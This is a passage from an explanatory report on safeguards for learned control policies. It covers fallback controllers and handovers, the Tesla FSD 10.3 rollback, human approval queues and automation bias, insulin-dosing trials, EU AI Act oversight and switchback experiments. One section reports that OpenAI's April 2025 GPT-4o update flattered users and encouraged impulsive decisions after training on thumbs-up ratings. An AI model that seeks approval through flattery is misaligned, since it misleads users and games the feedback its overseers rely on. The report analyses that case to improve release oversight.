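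This margin rules out much of the range of setpoints the policy could otherwise use. A setpoint of 7.5°C, for example, is well below the limit but above the trigger. The operator can recover some of that range by reading the sensor every minute, which raises the trigger to 8.2°C. On mild days, when the water might warm by only 0.05°C a minute, the operator could also raise the original trigger to 8.6°C. If the sensor might read 0.3°C too low, the original trigger would have to drop to 7.1°C.

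The calculation also shows a flaw in the operator's rule for missing data, which lets the policy continue until three readings in a row are missing. If the last good reading was 7.3°C, the water could warm for 18 minutes and reach 10.9°C before the fallback takes effect. The operator therefore changes the rule to allow one missing reading only if the last good one was below 6.4°C, and two only if it was below 5.4°C.

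The trigger check runs inside the building, as does the timer that checks for the central monitor's signal. A handover at the trigger does not count as stopping the trial, so control can return to the old system without the operations manager's approval.

### Google's eight mechanisms and later additions

In 2018, Google let software control the cooling of several data centres directly, after two years in which an earlier system had only advised the operators. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, listed eight safety mechanisms:

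1. The software estimated its uncertainty and discarded actions in which it had little confidence.
2. It checked the remaining actions in the cloud against the operators' limits, and the local control system then checked them against its own.
3. The cloud software and the data centre stayed in constant communication.
4. A monitor watched continuously for breaches of the safety limits.
5. After a breach, control passed automatically to a neutral state.
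6. The transfer was smooth, to avoid sudden changes in the plant.
7. Hand-written rules were ready to take over.
8. A human could override the software at any time.

The second check runs on site and protects against faults the cloud software cannot detect, such as a command corrupted in transit or a local limit that changed that morning. But both checks can miss a danger if the operators never wrote a limit for it.

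The automatic handover in Google's list came after a breach of the limits, whereas Simplex switches while the fallback can still prevent one. The difference may be small in practice, because an operator can set the software's limits well inside the dangerous ones. Gamble and Gao reported energy savings of about 30% on average, but did not report how often the backup rules took over or how well the transfers went, so there is no public evidence of how reliable each part of the design was.

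Luo and colleagues built on Google's system and added protection against bad data. If a reading was missing, their software could substitute a recent one from within a set period before it. When the building system took control away from the policy, building managers and engineers investigated why, and the team built tools to find the data faults responsible. The engineers had also tuned the hand-written rules before the trial, which improved the fallback and made the energy comparison stricter.

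More recent designs move the learned controller into the building. *From Data to Valves* (2026) describes a deployed heating and cooling system that learns on a local device, so it does not need a cloud connection for each decision. Its safety limits are part of the controller's structure, and its developers proved a bound on how much one corrupt reading can influence the forecasts. That bound would help with a single bad value but not with a sensor that drifts for months.

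*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda, still uses Simplex for control during operation. It proposes setting the monitor's thresholds from failures found in testing and basing the monitor's safety conditions on formal proofs. Under this proposal, the invented operator would measure the delay in each building instead of assuming it is three minutes.

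### Tesla's withdrawal of Full Self-Driving Beta 10.3

Tesla had to withdraw a release from thousands of cars in October 2021. The main source, Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), filed with NHTSA, identifies the release as firmware 2021.36.5.2. NHTSA called it FSD 10.3, as quoted in FenderBender's *Tesla Recalls 12K Units Over Software Error*.

The fault was in the connection between two computer chips. They could lose contact when a parked car woke from certain standby modes in which one chip was in a low-power state. The neural networks that processed video on that chip then ran less consistently, so they sometimes estimated negative speeds for other vehicles, which could trigger false collision warnings or sudden automatic braking. Unnecessary braking increases the risk of a rear-end collision.

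The withdrawal took less than two days:

| Time in October 2021 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late Saturday 23rd | Tesla releases the software to owners in the test programme |
| Sunday 24th, morning | Owners begin to report false warnings and braking |
| Within hours | Tesla cancels pending installations, turns off the warnings and automatic emergency braking on affected cars, and/or restores earlier software |
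| Sunday evening | Engineers reproduce the fault, find its cause and write a correction |
| Monday 25th, morning | After overnight tests, Tesla begins to send out the corrected version and turns the two functions back on in cars that have it |
| Tuesday 26th | Tesla decides to issue a recall |

Tesla gave no clock times, but the gap between the release and the first reports was probably half a day or less. The company counted 11,728 affected vehicles, up from 11,704 in its original filing. It received 39 owner reports that were or might have been related to the fault, about one for every 300 cars, and knew of no crashes or injuries. By 29 October, all but 17 cars had the corrected software, and by 12 November every car did.

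Tesla rolled back quickly and at several levels. It cancelled installations, which stopped the fault from spreading, withdrew part of the system by turning off the braking function, and returned some cars to earlier software. It did not report how many cars received each treatment.

In cars where Tesla turned off automatic emergency braking, the rollback prevented false braking but also left the system unable to brake for real obstacles. That was reasonable for a day or so while engineers worked on a correction, but it would have been harder to justify for a month.

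According to Tesla's account, customers gave the first warnings. They could do so because drivers notice when a car brakes for no reason. Nobody in the invented operator's buildings would notice extra wear on a chiller, so a plan that depends on complaints would miss it. Tesla's fault also appeared only after a particular sequence of sleeping and waking, so testing the neural networks on recorded video would probably not have revealed it.

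### Why a rollback can fail

The fallback may have stopped working properly while the learned policy was in charge. Sha and colleagues describe a factory where the technician who wrote the control programs had left, and the last attempt to change them had shut down the process. A building can get into the same position within a year if someone replaces a chiller, renames a sensor and updates only the learned policy's settings. In Luo and colleagues' trials, the software that turned the policy's choices into equipment commands changed several times, but the old rules still got regular use because the two controllers alternated daily. An operator that runs the learned policy all year needs another way to keep the fallback in use.

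The fallback controller also needs accurate information about the plant's current condition. If it starts counting the minutes since each chiller last stopped only when it takes control, it might restart a chiller that stopped ten minutes ago, or wait two hours to start one that is ready. Sha and colleagues therefore start the replacement controller early, give it live readings and the old controller's stored information, and hand over control only once its output has settled. There is no time for this in an emergency, so the fallback has to run in the background all the time.

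An older learned model can have similar trouble. Luo and colleagues found that recalibrating sensors made their readings jump. If the operator recalibrates a sensor in June and then restores a model from May, the model will interpret that sensor's new readings using the old calibration.

Another danger is repeated switching. If the learned policy regained control as soon as the water fell below 7.4°C, it could warm the water again and be switched off at the next reading. With readings every five minutes, this could happen 144 times a day. Frequent switching wears out equipment, and Nesti and colleagues warn that alternating between two controllers can make a system unstable. They suggest using separate thresholds for switching the learned policy off and back on, or blending the two controllers' outputs.

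The hypothetical operator returns control to the learned policy only after the water has stayed at or below 7.0°C for two hours. This still allows up to 12 handovers a day, which is too many, so after a second handover within 24 hours the old system keeps control until the chief engineer has reviewed the case. Hobbs and colleagues call a switch *latched* if it holds until a release condition like these is met.

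People may disable a monitor that switches to the fallback too readily. During the development of the F-16 system, one pilot said that a single false recovery would probably make pilots turn it off. Its designers therefore put doing no harm first, not interfering with the pilot second, and preventing collisions third. The system does not activate during landing or mid-air refuelling, for example. The operator needs similar exceptions, such as when a technician is working on a chiller that the fallback might start.

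Even a perfect handover cannot undo earlier harm. Rooms may stay hot for hours, and wear on the chiller is permanent. Luo and colleagues left out the two hours of data after each change of controller, so that one controller's effects would not distort the other's results. This makes sense for comparing energy use, but doing the same for overheating would discard excursions that a bad policy caused just before it lost control and that began only after the handover. The operator therefore counts any serious excursion that begins within two hours after a handover against the previous controller.

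### Rehearsing the handover

In this hypothetical example, the operator rehearses the handover in every building before launch, with an engineer on site. In separate tests, the engineer feeds the plant's control system a false reading of 7.5°C, disconnects the network, and shuts down the policy's software. In a fourth test, the engineer has the software send a forbidden action to check that the plant rejects it. After each handover, the engineer records how long the fallback took to act, how warm the water became, and whether any chiller started when it should not have.

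The results can change the trigger temperature. If the fallback takes four minutes in one building instead of three, the water has nine minutes to warm instead of eight, so that building's trigger has to drop from 7.4°C to 7.2°C.

One successful rehearsal in each building is only modest evidence that handovers are reliable. If all 40 handovers work, the true failure rate could still be as high as 7%, at 95% confidence. Monthly rehearsals would provide 480 tests a year, and if none failed, the upper limit would fall to about 0.6%. That calculation assumes independent failures, so it is little use for estimating the risk of a software fault that would affect every building at once. The operator therefore also rehearses stopping the whole fleet at once, which could reveal, for example, that 40 simultaneous requests overload the central server.

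Most rehearsals of the fallback should take place in mild weather, when a mistake does little damage. But a fallback that takes over smoothly on a cool morning may not do so in a heatwave, so the operator also holds some rehearsals in hot weather, starting each one when the water is well below the trigger temperature.

### Evidence required before the policy returns

In the traditional Simplex design, once the fallback takes over, it keeps control permanently. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) allowed the neural controller to regain control, and retrained it after it proposed a potentially unsafe action. They applied this to a ground robot avoiding obstacles and to an artificial pancreas. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) allows the high-performance controller to resume control once the system is safe and stable.

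That condition is enough after an isolated handover on a hot afternoon. The operator adds that the sensors must be giving plausible readings, and that the learned policy must have been proposing permitted actions in the background. But a cool plant does not show that a faulty policy has improved. The water may be cooler simply because the sun has set. After restoring an old model, withdrawing part of the range or stopping the fleet, the operator requires:

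- a known cause, and a way to reproduce the fault from recorded data or on spare equipment;
- a corrected version that responds properly to the original incident and to variations of it, such as a higher cooling load;
- a repeat of the tests before launch, including two weeks in shadow mode;
- a new handover rehearsal in every building the policy will control;
- a restart in one building, within a narrow operating range.

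Tesla met the first condition within a day because its engineers found a sequence that produced the fault every time. They could repeat the sequence with the corrected software and see that the fault did not occur. Testing for a higher rate of rare excursions is much harder, because a policy with three times the incumbent's rate would still have a 66% chance of running for two weeks in one building without a serious excursion.

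Sometimes nobody will find the cause of the excursions. If they all happened when it was above 30°C outdoors, the operator can turn the policy back on in cooler weather and use the old system on hot days. If they have nothing in common, the policy stays off.

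## Requiring human approval for high-risk actions and releases

The filter, the stop conditions and the fallback controller all work without human approval, and they mostly protect against dangers that someone described in advance. A person can sometimes recognise a bad decision that no rule covers. But people are slow and get tired, so the operator of the 40 buildings has to choose which few decisions to send for human review.

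### Sorting actions by risk

For each kind of action, the operator considers how much harm it could do, whether anyone could undo it, how unfamiliar it is and how long the decision can wait.

The software blocks any action that could do severe and permanent damage. Letting a person approve such an action would only add a way for it to happen by mistake. Human approval suits actions that could do real harm but can wait ten minutes. If an action can't wait for approval, either the policy takes it and an engineer reviews it later, or the fallback controller takes over.

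| Proposed action | Harm if wrong | Can anyone undo it? | Can it wait? | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the setpoint between 6°C and 7°C in familiar weather | Slight | Yes, within minutes | Yes | Carry out, and review a weekly sample |
| Start another chiller because the load is rising fast | Some extra wear | Partly | No | Carry out, and review the same day |
| Turn off a chiller on a hot afternoon, leaving no spare | A serious excursion | Not for two hours, the minimum time before a restart | Yes | Approval first |
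| Combine a setpoint and a pump speed that never occurred together in past data | Unknown | Usually | Yes | Approval first |
| Make the water cold enough to risk freezing | A ruined chiller | No | Yes | Forbidden |

Novelty depends on the conditions as well as the action. A setpoint of 6.8°C may be routine in April and unfamiliar in the first heatwave of the year. The operator can measure novelty by counting similar hours in the policy's own records.

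Risk classes need measurable definitions, because people disagree about what is risky. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers judged 125 actions by AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks such as running commands on a computer. The reviewers' agreement scored 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is full agreement. Reviewers can more easily agree on whether an action "turns off a chiller when it is above 28°C outdoors and there is no spare" than on whether it is a "risky change to the chillers".

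### Approving an action, a range or a release

The operator leaves single actions to the duty engineer, wider ranges of actions to the chief engineer and releases to the operations manager. Each of these approvals permits more than the one before. The duty engineer might let one building run without a spare chiller for an afternoon. If the chief engineer lets the policy do so whenever it is below 25°C outdoors, the policy may do it thousands of times without further approval. A new release can change what the policy does in every state, including states nobody anticipated.

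Permissions can also widen through habit. After approving the same request 40 times, the duty engineer will want the software to stop sending it. That may be sensible, but it changes the operating range, so the chief engineer first has to review what happened after each of those 40 approvals and what the weather was at the time.

In 2016, Google began using software to recommend cooling settings for its data centres. Operators checked the recommendations before making the changes themselves. Gamble and Gao report that the operators learned some better practices this way, such as spreading the cooling load over more equipment. But the operators also complained that following the advice took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether Google could get similar savings without that work.

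When Google let the software act directly in 2018, it restricted the software to a narrow operating range and accepted smaller savings. In effect, the company now approved a range instead of individual actions. Energy efficiency was only 12% better than the historical baseline when direct control began, and the saving took nine months to reach about 30%. Gamble and Gao credit the growing amount of data for the improvement, although a comparison with past performance can't rule out the effect of other changes at the sites.

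### Handling 58 requests a day

If 0.5% of the policy's 11,520 daily decisions need approval, the duty engineer gets about 58 requests a day, or one every 25 minutes. At four minutes each, reviewing them takes just under four hours a day. Because requests also arrive at night and at weekends, covering all 168 hours of the week takes at least five people working 40 hours each.

Requests also bunch together. If they arrive at random and each takes *s* minutes to answer, the average wait before the engineer opens one is

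wait = *s* × ρ / (2(1 − ρ))

where ρ is the share of the engineer's time that the requests fill. Suppose 30 of the 58 arrive between one and five in the afternoon. That is 7.5 an hour, so ρ is 0.5 and the average wait is two minutes. On a hotter day with 14 requests an hour, ρ rises to 0.93 and the wait would settle at 28 minutes. At 15 an hour, the engineer would never catch up.

A request that has waited 28 minutes is useless, because the prediction behind it covered only the next 15. The operator therefore gives the engineer ten minutes to answer each request. Meanwhile, the plant keeps its current settings, and the automatic handover at 7.4°C still works. If nobody answers in time, the fallback controller takes over that building under the usual rules for handing control back. Silence must never count as approval, because requests are most likely to go unanswered when the engineer is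 busiest.

The policy decides every five minutes, so it can repeat a request before the first one lapses, and the software merges the repeats. The software also groups similar requests from different buildings, since a heatwave could produce 40 at once and the engineer can answer only two in ten minutes. One wrong answer then affects the whole group, so the operator limits each group to five buildings. Two answers would therefore cover only ten of the 40 buildings, and the other 30 would go back to the old rules. If that happens often, the operator can narrow the operating range so that the policy stops proposing the actions that cause the queue.

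Sending more actions for approval can make the plant less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* illustrates this with one system that sends its reviewer five actions a day and another that sends 500. The second has more oversight but a worse outcome because the reviewer tires. Suppose three of the actions proposed each day across the 40 buildings would do harm. If the operator sends the 20 most suspicious actions, including two harmful ones, and an alert engineer catches 80% of the harmful actions sent, the review stops an average of 1.6 a day. If the operator sends 200, including all three harmful ones, and a tired engineer catches 30% of them, the review stops an average of 0.9. These catch rates are invented, but an operator can measure its own.

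### What the approver needs to see

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a basic procedure for AI agents. The agent pauses before a consequential action, gives a person structured information, and continues only after an explicit decision that the system records. In the invented operator's buildings, each request shows:

- the proposed action, the current setting and what the incumbent controller would do;
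- the predicted water temperature, how far the ten networks disagree about it, and the limit;
- the sensor readings behind the prediction, with any doubtful sensor marked;
- how often the policy has done something similar, and what happened next;
- whether anyone can undo the action, how much time is left, and what will happen if nobody answers.

The raw readings matter because the same model chose the action and made the prediction. If that model is wrong about the pumps, its prediction will make a bad pump setting look harmless.

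Rejecting a request should take no more work than approving it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort. A form that requires a written reason for rejections but not for approvals could have the same effect. The engineer should also be able to change a request, for example by allowing 6.8°C instead of 7°C. Amazon's Bedrock Agents has an option that returns control to a person, who can alter the details before the software proceeds.

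### Approvers who almost always agree

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of the programming assistant approve 97% of its permission prompts. Anthropic was arguing for a mode that replaces manual review, and most of the prompts were probably for safe commands, so the approval rate alone does not show that users were careless. But the rate does limit how much harm they could have prevented. If three of 58 requests are harmful and a user rejects only 3% of all requests, at least 40% of the harmful ones are approved, even if every rejection is correct.

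Measuring an approver's performance requires requests that are known to be bad. Hyrax, a software vendor, reports that in Anthropic's test of its own product, people stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier stopped 89%. These figures are second-hand, and prompts in a coding session come much faster than requests from a chiller plant. At the same 13.6%, though, the duty engineer would stop one harmful action every two and a half days and approve about six other harmful actions in that time.

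Experts also defer to software. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. The AI product was simulated, so these figures do not show how often radiologists make such mistakes in practice.

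This tendency to accept a computer's answer despite contrary evidence is called automation bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers nine studies that found it and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks similar to their usual work. The radiologists are an exception, since they showed the bias even though they were experts reading medical images.

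Other clinical results vary just as widely. In a pilot study, *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a group of mostly nurses accepted half of the incorrect recommendations. The paper contrasts this with an earlier study of 223 dermatologists, who relied little on AI advice of any kind. An operator cannot assume that its own engineers will match the catch rate from one of these studies.

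The operator can test the engineers who approve requests. Twice a week, the software inserts a request that another engineer has deliberately made wrong, such as turning off a chiller when the spare is already broken. The software never carries out these test requests, even if they are approved. After a year, the engineers will have seen about 100 of them. If they catch 80, their true catch rate is probably between 71% and 87%. If they catch 20, the operator should stop relying on approval and narrow the operating range.

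Without such tests, an operator may learn too late that the review has stopped working. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that overloaded reviewers can stop checking properly long before any failure reveals it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing can also weaken the skills it depends on, because people who only watch a system lose practice in running it. The duty engineers therefore take turns running a plant by hand for a few hours in mild weather.

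Fewer but broader approvals might get more attention. Hyrax reports that Claude Code's users rejected 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual prompts. People may read plans more carefully, but they may also reject a safe plan because they wanted something else done. Broad permissions may also let through more overreaching actions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports that, among its first 94 participants, people who wrote permission rules in advance blocked 25 percentage points fewer overreaching actions than people in a human-approval group (95% interval: 10 to 40 points). The human-approval group still approved 40% of the overreaching actions shown in its prompts. Before approving a proposed range, the chief engineer should therefore see what it would have allowed over the past year, since a rule can sound sensible and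 still permit too much.

### The insulin trial

A hospital in Shanghai tested a learned policy for dosing insulin, with doctors making the final decision on every dose. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023, *Nature Medicine*) describes the system, RL-DITR, which recommends doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. Insulin lowers blood sugar, so a wrong dose can leave it high or make it dangerously low.

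The training data covered 12,981 patients and 119,941 days of treatment. One model learned to predict how a patient's blood sugar would respond to insulin, and the policy practised on that model. The training also penalised doses that differed from what doctors had prescribed, to keep the recommendations within a reasonable range. Testing then went through four stages:

1. The researchers compared the system with 15 doctors on the records of 40 past patients, using an expert panel's doses as the reference. The system's average error was 1.18 units of insulin. Junior doctors averaged 1.46, intermediate ones 1.27 and senior ones 0.95.
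2. With records from a second hospital, a panel compared the system's plans with those of the treating doctors without knowing which was which. It preferred the system's plan 64.2% of the time, and 65.8% when it repeated the review at least two weeks later.
3. The first hospital connected the system to its live records, and doctors reviewed 40 plans for 20 patients at the bedside. In a repeat review at least two weeks later, they adopted 77.5% of the plans, more than the first time.
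4. Sixteen patients received doses based on the system's recommendations for up to five days. A doctor confirmed the doses twice a day and could reject any recommendation.

In the last stage, the doctors adopted 90.2% of the recommendations. Average blood glucose fell from 11.1 mmol/L in the first 24 hours to 8.6 in the last 24. The share of time in the target range rose from 61.4% to 85.5%, while the share below it stayed at just over 1%. Nobody had a severe episode of low blood sugar, but with only 16 patients, the true risk could still be as high as 17% per patient.

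The trial had no control group. To calculate how many patients they needed, the researchers assumed that doctors adjusting insulin as usual would lower average glucose by 2.5 mmol/L from a starting point of 11. Average glucose in the trial fell by the same amount, so the trial gives no reason to think that the patients did better than they would have with ordinary care. The safety results also depended on both the software and the doctors, who could reject a dangerous dose.

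Wang and colleagues interpret the higher adoption rate in the repeat review as growing trust. That is plausible, but adoption would also rise if doctors had started checking less carefully.

An overlapping team ran a larger trial of a different insulin system at about the same time. In *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 149 patients at three hospitals to doses recommended by the software or chosen by senior doctors. The software group spent 76.4% of the time in the target range, and the other group spent 73.6%. The 95% interval for the difference ran from 2.7 percentage points worse with the software to 8.0 better, so its lower end was well within the planned non-inferiority margin of 6 points.

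Doctors adopted 752 of the 760 recommendations in that trial, so their review can hardly explain the good result. This is encouraging about the software, but it also means the trial provides almost no evidence of whether those doctors would have caught a dangerous dose.

Another trial, *A Randomized Clinical Trial for Meal Bolus Decision Using Learning-based Control* (2024), found that doctors using a learning-based controller for mealtime doses did no worse than doctors giving the best usual care. But Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, searched for randomized trials up to July 2026 and found only seven, most of them small and short. Decentrialz's *Artificial Intelligence-assisted Insulin System in Type 2 Diabetes in General Wards* lists a further trial of 140 patients,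 led by the same Shanghai hospital, as still recruiting in August 2025. Doctors in general wards are usually less specialised in insulin, so they may need the advice more and be less able to spot a mistake in it.

### Approving a release despite testers' doubts

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. Before the release, test results looked good but some experienced testers were uneasy, and the company had to decide whether to proceed. GPT-4o does not control equipment, but the same choice can arise with any release.

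OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model update that made the model too eager to please. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Before the launch, offline test results were generally good, and the small number of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for this behaviour, known as sycophancy. It went ahead because of the favourable user results, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

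The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday, it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

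The A/B test was a poor check on this fault. The update's training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the A/B test also used those ratings. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would therefore tend to do well in the test. The invented operator would make the same mistake if it trained its policy using an energy meter that reads too low at part load, then measured the savings with the same meter.

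OpenAI has since said that problems with a model's behaviour can block a launch even when A/B results are good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight and to consider an extra trial with volunteers before some launches. This seems right, but one bad release does not show how often testers' doubts are justified, and a company that stopped for every doubt would block many good updates.

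The hypothetical operator asks anyone who objects to a release to write down the problem they fear. The release then waits for up to a week while someone else tests for that problem. An objection such as "It agrees with people too readily" would have been specific enough to test. If nobody can think of a suitable test, the new version goes to one building first. The operations manager could not review a new version this closely every day, so she approves the retraining procedure and its automatic tests once. She reviews an individual version only if it fails a test, someone objects to it, or the engineers have changed the procedure.

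### The legal duty in Article 14

Some systems also need outside permission, such as a regulator's permit for driverless cars. The European Union's AI Act instead requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 14* (European Commission, text as amended up to 27 July 2026) requires developers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, notice faults, override their output and stop them in a safe state. The oversight measures must suit the system's risk, autonomy and setting.

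Article 14 does not require a person to approve every action. Its closest requirement applies to remote biometric identification, such as recognising people in a crowd by their faces, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Exceptions are possible for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

The duty does not apply yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, it starts on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for Annex I products, which are already under EU safety law, such as medical devices. The invented operator would have to check whether its cooling policy counts as high-risk.

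The article also says that overseers must be able to remain aware of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal consequences of naming the bias in the law. Awareness may not help much in practice, because an engineer who has taken a course on automation bias can still approve requests without reading them.

The stop button must leave the plant in a safe state. In the 40 buildings, pressing it switches the plant to the fallback controller and leaves the power on, because cutting the power would also stop the cooling.

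## Choosing the unit of an A/B test when effects spill over

The ten-month comparison with the incumbent is an A/B test, in which the controller that runs at each place and time is chosen at random. The operator has to choose the *randomization unit*, which is what gets assigned to a controller. It can be a single decision, a building, a group of buildings or a day.

The usual analysis assumes that one unit's outcome does not depend on how the other units are assigned. Let *w<sub>i</sub>* be 1 if unit *i* gets the learned policy and 0 if it gets the incumbent. In principle, the unit's outcome *Y<sub>i</sub>* could depend on the whole list of assignments. The assumption is that

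*Y<sub>i</sub>*(*w*<sub>1</sub>, …, *w<sub>n</sub>*) = *Y<sub>i</sub>*(*w<sub>i</sub>*)

*Spillover*, an effect of treating one unit on the outcome of another, breaks this assumption.

### A gain that disappears at full launch

Suppose 2,000 people an hour request a taxi in a city with enough drivers to serve 1,600 of them, or 80%. The company gives a learned dispatch policy a random half of the requests. The policy assigns drivers faster than the old dispatcher and completes 880 of its 1,000 requests, or 88%. That leaves enough drivers for only 720 of the other 1,000 requests, so their completion rate falls to 72%. The test measures a 16-point difference, but the city still completes 1,600 trips. When the policy handles every request, there is no other half to take drivers from, so it completes 80%, the same as the old dispatcher did before the test.

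The company wanted to know the *global treatment effect*, which is the average outcome with every unit on the learned policy minus the average with every unit on the incumbent. Here, that is 80 − 80 = 0. A longer test would only narrow the confidence interval around 16.

Spillover can also hide a real gain. In *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023) describe a learned dispatch policy at the ride-hailing company Lyft. They expected it to spread drivers better across each city, which would also help riders still matched by the old method. If completion rose from 80% to 84% in both the treatment and control groups, the measured difference would be zero.

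### When the risk moves to untreated people

Suppose 10% of the taxi company's night-time passengers wait outdoors for more than 20 minutes. In the test, the learned policy cuts this to 5% for the half of passengers assigned to it but raises it to 17% for the other half. The policy appears to reduce long waits by 12 points, although the overall share has risen to 11%. A stop condition based on the difference between the groups would not trigger, because every extra long wait among the untreated passengers makes the policy look safer. The company therefore also needs a limit on the untreated group's rate of long waits, based on records from before the test.

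The people at risk may not be in the test. If a routing policy sends half of a company's delivery vans past a school to avoid a dangerous junction, the vans may have fewer crashes while children at the school face more traffic.

The invented operator's buildings share a duty engineer. Only the learned policy sends him requests for approval, and answering them delays his response to faults in the incumbent's buildings. Suppose this raises the incumbent's rate of serious excursions from 1.0 to 1.4 per 100 site-days, and the learned policy's rate is also 1.4. The difference is zero, so the learned policy is likely to pass the non-inferiority test even though the buildings overheat 40% more often than before. The operator can prevent this by having a second engineer look after the incumbent's buildings during the comparison.

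### From single users to whole cities

| Unit | Effects it contains | Spillover that remains | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| User or request | Effects on that person alone | Competition for drivers, stock or road space | Few, since there are thousands of units a day |
| Vehicle | Wear, energy use and passengers' comfort | Risk to surrounding traffic, and passengers taken from other vehicles | Drivers and routes differ |
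| Site, such as a building | Heat and equipment that the rooms share | Shared staff, power supply or training data | Few units, which may differ greatly |
| Cluster of nearby sites or districts | Most local competition | Movement across the cluster's boundary | Even fewer units |
| City | Nearly all competition for drivers and passengers | Trips between cities, and shared training data | Hardly any comparable units |
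| Block of time in one city or building | Everything that happens at the same moment | Carryover into the next block | Repeated handovers |

Larger units contain more of the spillover but leave fewer units to compare. The right unit depends on how the effects spread. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao, 2020) gives the example of a retailer testing a new method for planning promotions. Promoting some products takes sales from others, so a comparison between products would be misleading. Retailers instead treat the whole range as one unit and switch the method on and off over time.

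### How much 288 decisions can tell

Decisions in one building on one day share the same weather, occupants and equipment, so their outcomes tend to be alike. Suppose there are *m* readings, each with variance σ², and any two of them have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is

[*m*σ² + *m*(*m* − 1)ρσ²] / *m*² = (σ²/*m*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

The last factor, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, is the *design effect*, the ratio of the variance to what it would be if the readings were independent.

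With 288 decisions per day in a building and a within-day correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 287 × 0.05 = 15.35. A day's decisions therefore carry as much information as about 19 independent ones (288/15.35). If the operator assigns whole days but analyzes the decisions as if they were independent, it will underestimate the standard error by a factor of 3.9. The test's false-alarm rate would then be about 62% instead of the nominal 5%.

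Reading the sensors more often adds little information. With a reading every minute, the day's 1,440 readings would carry only as much information as about 20 independent ones, which is the limit (1/ρ) for this correlation. With a correlation of 0.2, the 288 decisions would be equivalent to about five independent ones. The operator can estimate ρ from the incumbent's logs before choosing the unit.

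Assigning whole buildings for the entire trial has a different problem, which is that the operator has only 40. Suppose energy use per square metre varies between buildings with a standard deviation of 20%. With 20 buildings on each controller, the 95% interval for the difference would be about ±12 percentage points, too wide to detect a 10% saving. Running the trial for longer would not narrow it much, because the differences between buildings would persist. Some buildings may also overheat more often than others, which the earlier ten-month calculation did not allow for. Comparing each building with itself under both controllers removes these lasting differences.

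### How a switchback test works

A *switchback test* alternates the same site or market between controllers over time. Farm researchers were using this design by the 1930s, feeding the same cow different diets in turn because milk yield varies so much between cows (Hu and Wager, *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing*, 2022).

The main difficulty is *carryover*, in which one period's controller affects outcomes in the next. If the learned policy leaves a building warm at midnight, the incumbent has to cool it.

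Bojinov and colleagues assume that carryover lasts for at most *m* periods. They use a reading only if the same controller has run in that period and the *m* periods before it. For a test of *T* periods, their estimate is

τ̂ = 1/(*T* − *m*) × Σ<sub>t=m+1…T</sub> [ *Y<sub>t</sub>L<sub>t</sub>*/P(*L<sub>t</sub>* = 1) − *Y<sub>t</sub>I<sub>t</sub>*/P(*I<sub>t</sub>* = 1) ]

*L<sub>t</sub>* is 1 if the learned policy has run for that whole time, and *I<sub>t</sub>* is 1 if the incumbent has. Each is 0 otherwise. Dividing by the probabilities makes up for the readings that the method leaves out.

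If the operator flips a coin between controllers too often, one controller rarely runs long enough to produce a usable reading, but flipping too rarely leaves few independent comparisons. Bojinov and colleagues worked out the schedule that minimises the worst-case error. The operator flips a fair coin once every *m* periods, where *m* is the number of periods the carryover lasts, except that the first and last blocks are twice as long. With 12 periods and carryover lasting two, the flips come at the start of periods 1, 5, 7 and 9. In a long test, about half the readings are usable. The schedule depends on the real duration of the carryover, so if the carryover lasts two hours, the flips come every two hours whether the company records outcomes hourly or half-hourly.

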